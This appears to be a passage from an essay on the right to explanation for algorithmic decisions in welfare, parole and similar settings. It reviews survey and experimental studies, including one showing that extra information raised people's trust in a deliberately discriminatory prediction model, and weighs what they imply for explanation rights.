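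Still, the study gives reason for caution about written explanations. The Austrian model was simple enough to draw as a flowchart, yet some adults who gave the text their full attention could not follow it. A claimant worried about her rent may find it at least as hard. Vredenburgh's free advocates and the case workers proposed by Huang and Grote would provide the conversation these readers wanted, but they would cost more than a letter.

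### Benefit claimants and former prisoners

Surveys of the general public mostly record the views of people who do not claim benefits. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) compared claimants with non-claimants in three studies of 3,249 people in the United States and Britain. In the first two studies, participants said whether they preferred an official or an AI program to handle a benefit application if the program was, for example, two weeks faster but wrongly refused 10 percent more people.

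In both the American and British studies, claimants favoured the program about six points less than other people did on a scale from 0 to 100. When non-claimants tried to answer as a claimant would, they overestimated claimants' willingness to use the program by 6.4 points in the American study and 4.2 points in the British one, even though the British participants earned money for good guesses. Claimants in the British study predicted non-claimants' answers with no significant error.

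These studies tested speed against accuracy, so they do not show whether claimants want explanations more than other people do. One hint is that claimants in the third study gave only about half as much weight to speed as other people did, and slightly less to accuracy. Dong and colleagues suspect that claimants care about other things that non-claimants overlook. Explanations could be among them, but so could privacy or dealing with a person.

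Half the British participants also learned that a claimant could appeal to an official. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their preferences. People may assume that claimants can appeal anyway, or they may think that a right to appeal does not make up for a wrongful refusal, which would be a reasonable view for someone who has waited months for a tribunal.

There is even less research on people in the criminal justice system. For *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole*, Savage, Nava and colleagues (2026) sent a paper questionnaire to 31 people who had been through parole. One of the researchers had spent more than 25 years in California prisons. The participants wanted help understanding what the parole board was looking for, including unfamiliar psychological ideas, and documenting what they had achieved in prison. They also wanted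 to reduce the work that parole creates for their families. Abolishing technology or the parole system was not their main request.

Much of the opacity the participants described came from people. Some felt that commissioners had fixed ideas about how a reformed prisoner should speak and behave, and that these ideas counted against them. This supports Vredenburgh's view that a right to explanation should cover human officials as well as software. The participants also wanted the explanation before the hearing so they could prepare, whereas most legal rights to an explanation begin after a decision.

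But everyone in the survey had been released, and the questions asked what technology might do for them, which encouraged people to ask for helpful tools. The survey did not test explanations of risk scores. There seems to be no comparable study that asks defendants like Owen what they want to know about a score before a judge uses it.

### Trust in a discriminatory model

An explanation can also persuade people to accept a decision they should reject. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, tested this with a deliberately racist model that predicted every Black man would fail the American bar exam and everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, the model was right 93.7 percent of the time, but predicting a pass for everyone would have been right 94.8 percent of the time.

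Eighty-three people each saw the model's predictions for eight candidates. One group saw little more than the candidates' profiles and the predictions. Another also saw figures on the model's accuracy, and a third saw charts and similar candidates as well. The additional information was true but didn't reveal the rule. The third group agreed with the model 82.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.5 percent in the other two, and trusted it significantly more than the first group did. In the first group, 12 of 28 people noticed a problem with race or gender. Fewer did in the groups with more information, and nobody in any group worked out the whole rule.

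This is good evidence against judging an explanation by how much information it contains or how satisfied people are with it, but weak evidence against giving people the actual reasons. One line stating that the model predicted failure because the candidate was a Black man would have exposed the model at once. The researchers left that line out on purpose, and an agency that wanted to protect a bad system could do the same. The sample was also small, and the participants were judging strangers. People judging decisions about themselves may be harder to reassure because they know their own circumstances.

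Trust is therefore a poor aim for an explanation unless the decision deserves it. Suppose half of the 1,000 claimants flagged by Marta's agency accept the flag, and a friendlier letter raises that to 70 percent among both the rightly and the wrongly flagged. A survey would record more trust, but 160 of the 200 additional people who accepted the flag would have been wrongly flagged, because 800 of the 1,000 claims were correct. A good letter to Marta would lower her trust in the score. A better experiment would therefore give some participants a wrong decision and others a right one, and measure whether the explanation made the first group more likely to object than the second.

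### From preferences to rights

Vredenburgh's argument depends partly on facts that surveys can help establish. It requires that the interest in explanations be weighty and widespread, and the high ratings for explanations in parole and other high-stakes decisions are some evidence that people see it that way. It also requires that the burden of providing them be tolerable, and the jurors' votes suggest that many informed people would accept a substantial loss of accuracy in exchange for explanations when the police are making the decision.

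But a vote cannot settle what any one person is owed. In her view, the arrangement must be one that nobody affected could reasonably reject. Most survey respondents will never face a benefit inspector or a bail hearing, so they risk little by giving up explanations. The findings about claimants add to this problem, because well-meaning people who try to speak for them tend to misjudge what claimants want.

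People's preferences also depend on what they are used to. The jurors asked less of AI systems in situations where they wouldn't expect a person to give reasons. If a benefit office has sent unexplained letters for years, claimants may have stopped expecting anything better, but that would be a poor reason to keep sending them.

Even if most patients don't care how a transplant system works, a hospital may still owe an explanation to a patient who asks. If only an opaque model can find the best match, the hospital has to choose between accuracy and explanation for all its patients, and the majority's preference for accuracy is a serious reason to use the model. With a formula like Marta's, the agency could print the reasons for those who want them without making the decision worse for anyone else.
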